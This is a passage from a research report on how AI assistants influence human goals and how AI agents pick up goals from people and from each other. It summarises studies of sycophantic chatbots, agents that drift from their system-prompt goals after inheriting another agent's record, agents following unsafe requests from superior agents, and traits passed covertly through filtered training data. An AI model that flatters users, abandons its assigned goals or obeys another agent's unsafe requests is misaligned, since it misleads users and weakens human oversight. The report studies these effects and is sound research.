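In a follow-up in September 2026, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the policies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment made a new decision about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect.

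So a single conversation can affect people for months, but most of the effect disappears. The effect is also probably more on beliefs than on goals. If persuasion depends on the number of factual claims, people may mainly have changed their minds about what a policy would achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues also instructed the fundraising AI to explain what each donation accomplishes. This could persuade people who had always wanted to help children but doubted that their 20 pence would make a difference. Someone who had started to care about the charity's work would be more likely to donate again months later. The lack of an effect on later donations therefore doesn't support the idea that the AI changed donors' goals, although it can't rule out a small or short-lived change.

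### Goals and values

Research on sycophancy comes closer to what people want for themselves and from each other. Chatbots are often sycophantic, meaning they agree with users and flatter them too much. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises work by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, which found that sycophantic answers can make people less willing to take responsibility and to repair a conflict with someone else. The answers also increased people's trust in the AI and their dependence on it. Wanting to make up with a friend is a goal in the sense used here. But a person might stop wanting to apologise only because the chatbot has convinced her that she did nothing wrong. Her belief about the quarrel would then have changed, but she may care about the friendship as much as before.

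The largest body of evidence from real use comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. They looked for signs that a conversation could disempower users by distorting their picture of reality, replacing their own value judgements, or leading to actions that don't fit their values. They define values as deep principles that guide a person across many situations.

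They illustrate the difference with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might give him a false belief by persuading him that the forest is worthless scrubland. It might pressure him into an inauthentic value judgement, such as putting economic needs above nature. Or it might write a public comment for him that doesn't express what he thinks. Of these three, only the value judgement comes close to a change of goal.

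Severe potential for any of these was rare. The most common severe form, distortion of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. For a service with ten million conversations a day, one in a thousand would still be 10,000 a day. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. In some of these, users asked Claude to write their romantic messages in full and apparently sent what it wrote.

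In a separate set of conversations that users had given feedback on, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. One possible reason is that the kind of people who leave feedback changed.

The study is relevant, but its design can't show that anyone's values changed. It measures the potential for harm because researchers who see only single conversations usually can't observe what a user valued before or did afterwards. They did find some cases of actual harm, including users who sent messages drafted by the AI and later regretted it. One typical remark was "it wasn't me". But this regret suggests that the users still held their own values and had acted against them. A user whose values had changed might feel no regret, and a single transcript would show little sign of the change.

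People may be more likely to adopt a goal from an AI when it influences them gradually, without their noticing, than when it suggests the goal openly. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from Microsoft, cites a study in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on goals an AI had written for them, even though the AI's goals were just as relevant and better worded. The paper also cites evidence that AI systems shape the requirements for a piece of work in ways that users don't always recognise.

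### What a study of goals would have to measure

None of these studies followed people's life goals or values over months of using AI. Molinaro and colleagues describe such research as future work. They propose that AI tools keep an explicit, regularly updated record of what users are trying to achieve, and suggest that long-term studies could use it to see how AI assistance affects people's objectives. But a record that the AI helps write would be a poor measure on its own, because the AI might influence the record as well as the person.

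A convincing study would need to assign assistants at random. Otherwise, people who already care about efficiency might be more likely to choose an assistant that stresses efficiency. At a firm like the furniture company, some planners would get an assistant that lists costs first, some would get one that lists late deliveries first, and some would work without one. The group without an assistant is necessary because people's goals also change with age and experience. Ideally, the study would randomize by office rather than by planner, since planners who sit together influence each other.

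The researchers would also have to separate goals from beliefs. They could give the planners pairs of schedules with their consequences stated, for example one that costs £200 more and one that delivers two sofas a day late. If Maria pays the £200 in January and refuses to in December, a new belief about the price of lorries can't explain the change, because she sees the price both times. Her beliefs about how much customers mind waiting might still have changed, so the schedule descriptions would have to cover that too. Real money should depend on at least some of the choices.

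Finally, the study would have to continue after the planners stopped using the assistants. If a new preference still appears six months later, in decisions the assistant never helped with, that is better evidence of a new goal than a preference that disappears within a week, which was probably a habit formed by using the interface. The researchers could also tell the planners how the assistants differed and ask whether they stand by their new priorities. Their answers would help show whether the influence was legitimate.

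Such a study would need many people. As a rule of thumb, an experiment that compares two groups has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference δ, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, if each group has about

n = 16σ²/δ²

members, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose people's goal scores had a standard deviation of 20 points and the assistants shifted them by 2, roughly what remained of the AI's effect on opinions in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues. The study would then need about 1,600 people per group, and more if it assigned whole offices. An experiment with a few dozen people that found nothing would prove very little.

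### Haven't media and advertising always done this?

Newspapers, schools and advertisers shaped what people want long before chatbots existed, so one could object that AI adds nothing new. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes a related conceptual point. It defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that the potential for losing it has long existed and does not depend on superintelligent AI.

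Hackenburg and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that AI will transform mass persuasion. People's limited attention and existing attitudes are obstacles to persuasion, and AI does not obviously remove either. A message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness. Their participants chatted for a median of 14 minutes, which is hard to achieve when people aren't paid to take part.

The usual reply is that AI differs in scale, personalisation and feedback. The argument from scale is strong, because hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and a company can run as many conversations at once as it can pay for, whereas a canvasser can hold only one. Assistants also reach people who are doing something else, such as writing an email, and are not on their guard, as they might be with an advertisement.

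The evidence on personalisation is more mixed. An assistant can respond to each person's own words, as it did in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment by continuing participants' sentences. But Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's advantage to the quantity of information it provides, which does not require knowing anything about the listener.

The most distinctive feature of AI's influence on people is feedback. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, a machine learned a bias from people, amplified it and passed it back to them, which did not happen among people alone. Across a large population, a loop like this could also make people more alike. Developers may strengthen such loops unintentionally, because they train assistants partly on users' approval. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential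 for disempowerment. A reward model they tested sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher, even though its developers had trained it to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers.

Recommender systems and targeted advertising already combine scale, personalisation and feedback to some extent, so AI assistants differ from them in degree. How much that difference matters depends on whether small effects add up. In their follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate how much of one conversation's effect remains. If ten conversations each had a lasting effect of 1.9 points and these effects added up, the total would be 19 points, more than the immediate effect of any persuader in their experiments. If the later conversations only repeated the same arguments, the total might be hardly more than 1.9.

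## How do AI agents take on goals from people and from each other?

AI agents take on goals from people through training and through instructions. Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of human writing, much of it about what people want. They then adjust the model with human feedback, and sometimes with written principles that its answers should follow. Both steps change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so the effects carry over to later conversations. Instructions given at run time enter the model's context, the text it can read while it works, without changing the weights. They lose their effect once that text is gone.

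AI agents can influence one another in the same two ways. An agent may read another agent's messages, or developers may train it on another agent's output. Most of the experiments below study how agents respond to what they read. These changes in behaviour are easy to see but may not persist outside that context.

### Learning values from behaviour

Developers usually use ratings or written rules to tell an AI system what people value. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) instead had agents infer this from people's behavior. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two chefs make onion soup in adjoining kitchens, and one has to walk much further for onions. The better-placed chef can leave an onion on a bridge for the other, but this takes time away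 from making soup and scoring points. Participants didn't know that the other chef was a computer program. In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14.

The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour a reward function that would explain it. Agents trained on either group learned to value onions in the pot, which is the point of the game. The agent trained on Latino players valued an onion on the bridge more, and it showed a stronger preference for sharing in six new kitchen layouts without further training. It also gave more in a different task, where an agent with a regular income could keep its savings or donate to a poorer agent.

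A learned reward function is closer to a goal than a copied movement is, because it can guide an agent in new situations. But the transfer from the soup task to the money task depended partly on the researchers, who decided by hand that "other agent has onion" was a case of "other agent has the resource". Behaviour is also an ambiguous guide to values, since a player who shares nothing may be selfish or may just be concentrating on the soup. And people varied more within each group than the groups differed on average, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21 onions per soup against a difference of 0.10 between the averages. An agent attuned to a group's average would therefore misjudge many of its members.

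The program also influenced the participants. In the second round, participants moved to the worse kitchen, and the program helped half of them. Those it helped shared considerably more in the third round than in the first, while the others hardly changed. An agent trained on participants' third-round play would therefore learn some of its generosity indirectly from the program.

### Conflicting instructions

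Run-time instructions are a quicker way to give an agent a goal, but they may come from several people. The company that deploys an agent usually gives it standing instructions in a system prompt, and users add their own requests. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when these conflict. They gave agents in a stock-trading simulation a system prompt to maximise profit, then a user message to minimise emissions. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run. The Gemini 2.5 Flash models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. If the furniture company told its assistants to put cost first and Maria told hers to put punctuality first, her assistant's priority might depend on which model the company had bought.

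### Inheriting another agent's drift

In their main experiments, Menon and colleagues study goal drift, which they define as an agent's behaviour moving away from the goal in its system prompt. The agent manages a portfolio for a fictional hedge fund. Each stock it can buy serves either profit or the environment, but not both. The agent also receives news and messages that push it towards the goal it was not given, such as a report of polluted groundwater near the fund's facilities.

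The researchers score drift at each step as

D = 0.5 − 0.5 × (G − W)/T,

where G is the money in stocks that fit the assigned goal, W is the money in stocks that serve the other goal, and T is the total budget. If a fund told to maximise profit has 80 of its 100 million dollars in profitable stocks and 20 million in environmental ones, D is 0.2. Zero means full adherence and 1 means that all the money serves the wrong goal.

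Over 30 steps of this pressure, GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted, while the newer models essentially did not. The researchers then gave each newer model the record of one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, with the original instructions still at the top, and let it carry on trading for ten more steps.

Several models that had resisted the messages now followed the record. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly increased the drift from the moment they took over. Models that reason at length before acting did better, but the reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal.

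In a harder version, the agent had to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then pursue profit. GPT-4o-mini acted as the agent until ten steps after the switch, when newer models took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero drift. The others typically put new money into profitable stocks but kept the environmental stocks they had inherited. An agent's own history can also cause drift. When the researchers rewrote the system prompt halfway through a run, Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal.

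Some of this drift may come from agents misunderstanding their instructions. The researchers compared two system prompts, one of which stated explicitly that the agent must use its whole budget, including stocks it already held. GPT-5-mini, which had followed its goal imperfectly, followed it consistently with the clearer prompt. Most other models improved slightly or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did marginally worse. Clearer instructions help some agents, but they don't reliably cancel the influence of a bad record.

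The effect was also weaker in a second setting, a hospital emergency room where the agent was instructed to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. When models took over a record that already showed drift, only Qwen3-235B drifted notably under pressure. That pressure was to treat the sickest patients first, which many people would consider the better goal, but the score counts any departure from the instruction as drift. All the tested models have successors, so their ranking may already be out of date.

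### Following the majority

An agent can also adopt a position from a group. In one published paper, agents built on ten models chose between arbitrary options after seeing what the others had chosen. They tended to choose the same, although nobody had asked them to agree, according to ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*. Dolan's August 2026 article for the news site PsyPost, *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, covers this paper and two follow-up preprints. Dolan writes that the preprints suggest this tendency can also make models accept wrong answers and "adopt unsafe values".

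The remark about values comes from *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), which tests only how agents choose between two opinions. Typically, 50 copies of one model each start with one of the two. The researchers repeatedly pick an agent at random, show it everyone else's opinion, and ask which opinion it wants to support. The agents have no memory, even of their own last answer. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, with topics ranging from immigration and gun ownership to cats versus dogs.

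Let m be the share of agents who support opinion A minus the share who support B. The probability that an agent chooses A was close to

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

Here β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h measures its own lean towards A. (The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.) Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A about 69 per cent of the time. When 95 per cent of the group supports B, m is −0.9 and the figure falls to about 6 per cent. A group that starts there can stay with B for a very long time, although it would have settled on A from an even start. In this model, that is possible when β is above 1 and the size of h is below

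√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

which is about 0.27 for β = 2. A stronger lean brings the group back to A.

The simulations largely behaved as the formula predicts. When copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they settled on self-identification. When 45 of the 50 copies started in favour of biological sex classification, nearly every run ended with that view. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the same model always came back to renewables. Gemma could get stuck on more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60 per cent for a Gemini model and 30 per cent for GPT-5-mini.

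A temporary minority could also change a group's opinion permanently. In one run on the gender question, 35 agents that never changed their opinion joined 50 ordinary agents and later left, and the ordinary agents kept the new opinion. In some cases, fewer than one stubborn agent for every ten ordinary ones was enough to change the group's opinion.

The press account's phrase "unsafe values" claims more than this evidence supports. De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it holds the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even start, such as preferring dogs when it would normally choose cats. The agents only named an opinion, and they had little to go on besides a list of the other agents' opinions. An experiment on rank gives more direct evidence about unsafe conduct. *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, in Science News, reports that language models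 playing subordinates were easier to persuade and more likely to follow unsafe requests from models playing their superiors. But the subordinates may have complied with those requests without adopting the goals behind them.

Results on whether stronger models conform more appear to conflict. De Marzo and colleagues find that more advanced models follow the majority more closely. But *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) finds that models with at least 27 billion parameters gave in to a wrong answer from their peers in 7.1 per cent of cases, compared with 27.8 per cent for models with up to 4 billion. The kind of question may explain the difference. A capable model can often check a factual answer for itself. People could do the same in the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, which inspired *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (2026), though many conformed anyway. A model can't check in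 the same way whether punctuality matters more than cost. Greater capability may therefore protect agents better from wrong facts than from other agents' priorities, but nobody has tested this directly. Making models resist their peers also has a drawback, because a model that never yields to its peers never accepts their corrections either, as *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) points out.

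### Conventions and committed minorities

Groups of AI agents can also develop conventions that no agent had at the start. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired 24 copies of a language model at random. Each agent in a pair picked a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent could see its own last five rounds but wasn't told that it belonged to a larger group. With each of the four models tested, the whole group came to use one letter, in most cases within about 15 rounds.

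The winning letter was not purely random, and testing agents one at a time would not always have predicted it. In a version with only Q and M, agents built on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time on their first move, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. But they reacted differently to the same sequence of wins and losses depending on the letter. By the third move they chose M about 56 per cent of the time, and each success with M made them more likely to choose it again.

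Once a group had agreed on a letter, the researchers added a committed minority of agents that always used the other one. When there were enough of them, the whole group switched. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent of the group. For the language models it ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their weaker letter without any committed agents. In August 2026, City St George's, University of London, announced a successor study of larger groups. It found that the group size at which collective behaviour changes depends on the model and on what the agents are deciding.

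The agents' goal stayed the same because each was prompted to maximise its own points. The letter was a means to that goal, so it made sense for agents to switch to the minority's letter when they met it often. Ashery and colleagues leave more realistic norms, such as those about gender and race, to future work. Agents might resist a minority more or less strongly when its convention conflicts with something they were trained to value.

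### Traits that pass through training data

Training can pass on an agent's traits more permanently than conversation can, even through data in which no person would notice them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, and have it continue sequences of random-looking numbers.
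2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

This happened in the original experiments only when teacher and student shared a base model, the trained network from which developers make more specialised versions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still gives that as a condition. The theory is that two copies of a network start with the same weights, so training one to imitate the other's output moves its weights in a similar direction, including weights unrelated to numbers.

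Newer evidence shows that a shared base model is not strictly necessary, but transfer is far weaker without it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students on number sequences and compared them with control students whose teachers had no special preference. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97 per cent of students preferred the teacher's favourite animal more than any control student did, and the median increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, the figures were 19 per cent and 0.8 points. Between Pythia and a different architecture, OLMo, they were 14 per cent and 2.5 points.

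Part of the signal is simply how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random, keeping only these frequencies. In Pythia models, the random sequences still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect.

The effect is also fragile. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a student trained to prefer wolves named them in 50 per cent of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, and in 13 per cent when it had none, compared with 9 per cent for the untrained model. They attribute the effect to LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the rest unchanged, because the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. But Tang and colleagues found it after training a whole model, so LoRA doesn't seem to explain every case.

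Student models can acquire traits other than their teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that some other trait increased more than the teacher's own in 75 per cent of 900 comparisons. For instance, a teacher that liked emerald could make its student like green more. Checking such a student only for the teacher's known quirks could miss what it had learned.

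A favourite colour is a preference that a model states when asked but does not act on. It is a separate question whether an aim that a model does act on, such as saving on transport, can pass through unrelated data in the same way. If it can, companies that train their assistants on one another's output would struggle to find the aim by reading the data.

### Strategies passed down the generations

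*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports the first well-known experiment on cultural evolution among language-model agents. The agents played the donor game, in which a player can give up resources so that another player receives a larger amount. After each of ten generations, the more successful half survived. New agents received advice from the survivors and wrote their own strategies. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o.

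All these models are now obsolete, and every population consisted of copies of one model. Cooperation may also have risen because Claude tended to write slightly more generous strategies each time it rewrote them, regardless of which agents survived. To allow a comparison, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds a neutral condition without selection. It also doesn't tell agents the rules of their market, so they can't plan around them. (Selection among AI agents raises larger questions when the survivors neglect what people want.) In both the donor game and the naming game, agents passed strategies to one another.

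In an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, AI agents developed shared practices that nobody had planned. *AI Is Developing a Culture of Its Own. That Could Be Dangerous* (Pillay, 2026) presents these practices as a sign of emerging AI cultures.

### Goals, or behaviour in one context?

A goal should show up in more than one situation. An agent that had come to care about emissions would buy low-emission stocks tomorrow without seeing yesterday's trades, and would favour the cleaner lorry if someone moved the agent to the furniture company. None of these studies of influence between AI agents ran that full test, and some of their results suggest that many agents would fail it. De Marzo and colleagues describe agents that return to their usual position when someone questions them alone, so this kind of conformity changes what an agent supports only while it is in the group.

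The trading experiment comes closest to showing that agents act on a different goal, because they had to choose between two outcomes and move money to achieve one. Yet some agents named the correct goal while holding portfolios that fit the other. They may have copied a pattern of trades or failed to work out what the goal required, without taking on a new one. Subliminal learning is more likely to produce a lasting change because it alters the model's weights, but a different system prompt can still remove most of the effect.

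Behaviour tied to one context can still do lasting damage if the context lasts. The assistants at the furniture company read the shared folder every morning, so a note about full lorries could affect their schedules for years without changing any assistant's weights. An auditor who tested Maria's assistant in a fresh conversation, without the folder, might find that it puts punctuality first, even though it still recommends full lorries when the folder is open.

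## Whose goals prevail when humans and AI agents learn from each other?

When two groups adopt goals from each other, the group that learns more slowly keeps more of its original goals. How much humans keep of theirs therefore depends on how readily they learn from AI agents, as well as how readily AI agents learn from them. Nobody has measured how fast either group adopts the other's goals, so researchers have mostly studied the question with mathematical models and simulations.

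### A minimal model

The model below is this report's own illustration, and its numbers come from no data. Put goals on a single scale, for example from 0 (only punctuality matters) to 1 (only cost matters). Let h be the average human goal and a the average AI goal. At each step, the two averages move towards each other:

h(t+1) = h(t) + β(a(t) − h(t))

a(t+1) = a(t) + α(h(t) − a(t)).

α is the rate at which AI agents adopt humans' goals, and β is the rate at which humans adopt AI agents' goals. If α = 0.2 and β = 0.05, AI agents move a fifth of the way toward humans' goals at each step, while humans move a twentieth of the way toward AI agents' goals.

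Subtracting the first equation from the second shows what happens to the goal gap:

a(t+1) − h(t+1) = (1 − α − β)(a(t) − h(t)).

At these rates, each step shrinks the gap to 75 per cent of its previous size, so a gap of 1 falls to about 0.06 after ten steps.

To find out where the two groups meet, look at the quantity αh + βa. Each step adds αβ(a − h) to its first term and takes the same amount from its second, so the total never changes. At the end h and a are equal, which means that both must equal

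(αh₀ + βa₀)/(α + β),

where h₀ and a₀ are the starting points. If humans start at 0 and AI agents at 1, the rates above bring both to 0.2. Humans have moved a fifth of the way and AI agents four fifths. If the two groups learn equally fast, they meet at 0.5. Only the ratio of the rates affects the meeting point, so α = 0.02 and β = 0.005 also lead to 0.2, though much more slowly.

With rates like these, both groups end up between their starting points. At the furniture company, the planners began the year at 80 and the assistants at 50, yet both finished at 45. Mutual learning alone can't produce that result, so something else must have moved at least one of the groups, such as a rise in fuel prices or a change in the assistants' training.

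### A constant push on AI goals

Suppose that something moves AI goals by an amount b at every step, whatever people want. (Competition among AI agents might do this.) The second equation becomes

a(t+1) = a(t) + α(h(t) − a(t)) + b.

Learning still removes a share α + β of the gap at each step, but the push now adds b. The gap settles at b/(α + β), where the two cancel out. It never closes, so humans keep moving towards the AI agents by β times the gap, or βb/(α + β) per step. The AI agents move at the same speed, because the push exceeds the pull of human goals by that amount. Both populations drift in the same direction for as long as the push lasts.

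With b = 0.01 and α = 0.2, the results depend on β as follows.

| β | Goal gap | Human goal drift per step | Human goal drift over 100 steps at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

Human goals can therefore drift faster even when the gap is smaller. The gap is widest when humans learn nothing from AI agents, and human goals then don't change. If humans learn as readily as AI agents, the gap is half as wide, but human goals move half the length of the scale in a hundred steps.

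Some ways of narrowing the gap avoid this drawback. Doubling α to 0.4 while β stays at 0.05 reduces the gap from 0.04 to about 0.022 and the drift from 0.002 to about 0.001. These figures don't show whether anyone could set the two rates deliberately.

### What the minimal model leaves out

The version without a push is a two-member case of the averaging model that Morris DeGroot published in 1974, in which everyone in a connected network eventually agrees. In Friedkin and Johnsen's 1990 extension, people stay partly attached to their initial opinions, and disagreement usually persists. The minimal model includes neither this attachment nor the number of humans and AI agents.

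Averages can also hide disagreement. A population split evenly between 0 and 1 has the same average as one in which everybody is at 0.5. A few agents may have disproportionate influence, as the bots did in the network experiment that Han and colleagues cite, but the minimal model would treat them as a tiny change in *a*.

Most importantly, the model doesn't represent the outside world, so people can't discover from experience that a goal serves them badly or that they misjudged its consequences. The next two research models include some feedback from reality, and both show how AI agents might weaken it.

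### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) use "lock-in" to mean a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle or vanish. They suspect that language models could cause it through a feedback loop in which a model learns what people believe, repeats it to them, and then learns again from the people who heard it.

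Their formal model is about beliefs, not goals. One AI system and N − 1 humans try to estimate an unknown number μ, such as the percentage of customers who would accept a late sofa. At every step, each makes a new measurement with some random error and averages all its own measurements so far into a private estimate. Each then forms an overall estimate by combining its private estimate with the overall estimates it hears from others, giving more weight to the more confident ones. The humans hear only from the AI system, which hears from all of them.

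Trust determines how much of the other's confidence each party accepts. The AI system multiplies each human's confidence by λ₁, and each human multiplies the AI system's confidence by λ₂. A value of 1 means taking the other's estimate as seriously as one's own, and a value of 0.1 means accepting only a tenth of the other's confidence.

A person and an AI assistant that learn from each other risk counting the same evidence twice. Suppose Maria believes that 30 per cent of customers would accept late delivery of a sofa, and her assistant includes her estimate in its own. When it later gives her an estimate close to 30 per cent, she takes this as independent confirmation and becomes more confident. The assistant then learns from her increased confidence.

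One trip around the loop multiplies this echoed confidence by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If the product is below 1, each echo is weaker than the last, and new measurements continue to affect the group's beliefs. If it is above 1, the echoed confidence grows exponentially while confidence from actual measurements grows only linearly, so new measurements eventually make almost no difference and the group is stuck with its early errors. Qiu and colleagues conclude that beliefs converge on the truth with probability 1 when the product is at most 1, and with probability 0 when it is larger. They also ran 15 numerical simulations for each of three values of the product. At 0.9 the group's estimates approached the truth, at 1.0 they did so with too much confidence, and at 1.1 every run settled on a false value. The proof also extends to trust that differs between people and changes slowly over time.

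How easily the threshold is crossed depends on whether the AI system trusts each person less as the group grows. If it trusts each person just as much in a crowd as in a small group, then with one AI system and 100 humans, it is enough for λ₁ and λ₂ both to exceed 0.1. If it instead treats its 100 users together as one informant, λ₁ is 0.01 and the product is λ₂, so lock-in requires people to trust the AI system more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member less as a group grows. They give the example that a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a private talk with five friends.

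The theorem also allows estimates to end up very close to the truth. It shows only that the probability of converging on the exact truth is zero, and it gives no minimum size for the error. Its notation also contains a slip. As printed, the theorem is about the private estimates, which are plain averages of independent measurements and do converge on the truth. The proof deals with the overall estimates, and the result makes sense only for those. Qiu and colleagues leave open how far fact-checking, and AI capabilities that don't come from human beliefs, would counteract the loop.

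The agents in the formal model update on evidence about a fact, such as the share of tolerant customers. The right weight to give to punctuality may have no true value, so the model does not show that the same loop would occur with goals. Such a loop could still make the planners more and more certain of a priority that nobody had examined, and less willing to revise it when customers complain.

### Simulated users and a simulated authority

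Qiu and colleagues simulated such a loop in ordinary language. They had 100 copies of the small language model GPT-4.1 Nano play people with opinions and another copy play an authority. The opinions came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue with them. The four topics included whether population decline would be good for future generations and whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring.

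In each round, the authority read the group's opinions and gave its own. The agents then updated their opinions. They knew how much they were supposed to trust the authority, but didn't know that it had learned its views from them. A stronger model rated every opinion from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end of the scale.

Opinions converged on all four topics. On the Ginsburg question, the agents began in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds they were tightly clustered around 0.9. All four groups finished near 0.1 or 0.9, and the researchers report the same pattern across eight runs.

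Some of this convergence on extremes may come from the instructions. The prompts told each agent that the authority had expertise. They also required the agent to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words and prohibited it from calling the issue complex. De Marzo and colleagues found that copies of a single model tend to follow a majority when they can see one, so a group of copies is a poor substitute for a varied human population. The agents also received no new evidence during the simulation, so it could not test whether they would resist evidence, which is the main thing that distinguishes lock-in from ordinary agreement. Qiu and colleagues list simulations with new evidence as future work.

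### Does real usage show a loss of diversity?

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 models. The conversations took place on a third-party website over about a year. The researchers first removed 97,809 conversations with near-identical openings, most of which came from people using the site to run their own software. They then had a language model extract the concepts in each conversation and grouped about 5.4 million of them into a tree, with specific concepts at the bottom and broad clusters at the top. Their main analysis covers the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

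The main measure of diversity depends on how closely related two randomly chosen concepts are. For each pair, the researchers find the smallest cluster that contains both. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and S the number in that cluster, diversity is

D = 1 − log(average of T/S)/log T.

Suppose the tree has 10,000 concepts, and the smallest cluster shared by each pair contains 100. T/S is 100, and D is 0.5. If the only cluster each pair shares is the whole tree, D is 1. If all the concepts are identical, D is 0.

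The researchers tested two predictions, one of which was that the diversity of users' messages would fall over time. Diversity across all concepts fell for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but diversity among value-related concepts fell for GPT-4 and rose for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The other prediction was that the trend would turn downwards whenever the website switched to an updated version of a model, which OpenAI would have trained on newer human data. The main measure showed this turn at all three switches the researchers could study. The result was less stable for the last update of GPT-3.5 Turbo, where four of the six diversity measures showed no statistically significant change.

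A separate analysis followed the most active 1 per cent of users and accounted for their language, habits and the passage of time. Diversity was lower on all six measures after updates, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. The result for the main measure narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.07). Qiu and colleagues call their findings early-stage evidence and say they aren't yet certain why the drops occurred.

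Several rival explanations are possible, and the researchers raise most of them themselves:

- Users may have divided their work differently between GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. This could explain opposite trends in the two models, although the researchers doubt that it explains the difference for moral and political topics.
- People who find a chatbot unhelpful tend to leave, which changes the mix of users. Diversity fell with greater use among heavy users but rose among light users, and the researchers think such departures are a likely reason for the second pattern.
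- Something else may have changed around the same dates. The method assumes that outside influences change smoothly, and a school term or a news event may not.
- An updated model differs from its predecessor in more than its training data. If it is better at some tasks, users may bring it more of those tasks without any change in their beliefs.

The researchers argue against two other explanations. A rush to try a new version should fade, but the analysis of heavy users looks for a lasting change. People switching to other chatbots probably didn't cause the sudden turns either, because rival companies' releases did not coincide with the updates.

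A workshop abstract for *The Lock-in Hypothesis* says that signs of falling diversity in ChatGPT usage data prompted the study. If the study tested the hypothesis on the same data, those data can illustrate it but can't independently test it.

Even a well-established drop would show only that people write to a chatbot about a narrower range of subjects. It would not show that their opinions had converged, since users who all ask about abortion may disagree about it completely. The subjects people ask about are even weaker evidence of their goals. Qiu and colleagues suggest a better test, in which a browser extension alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen users. The same method could work for goals if the researchers also measured people's choices.

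### Assistants that hold people to their past values

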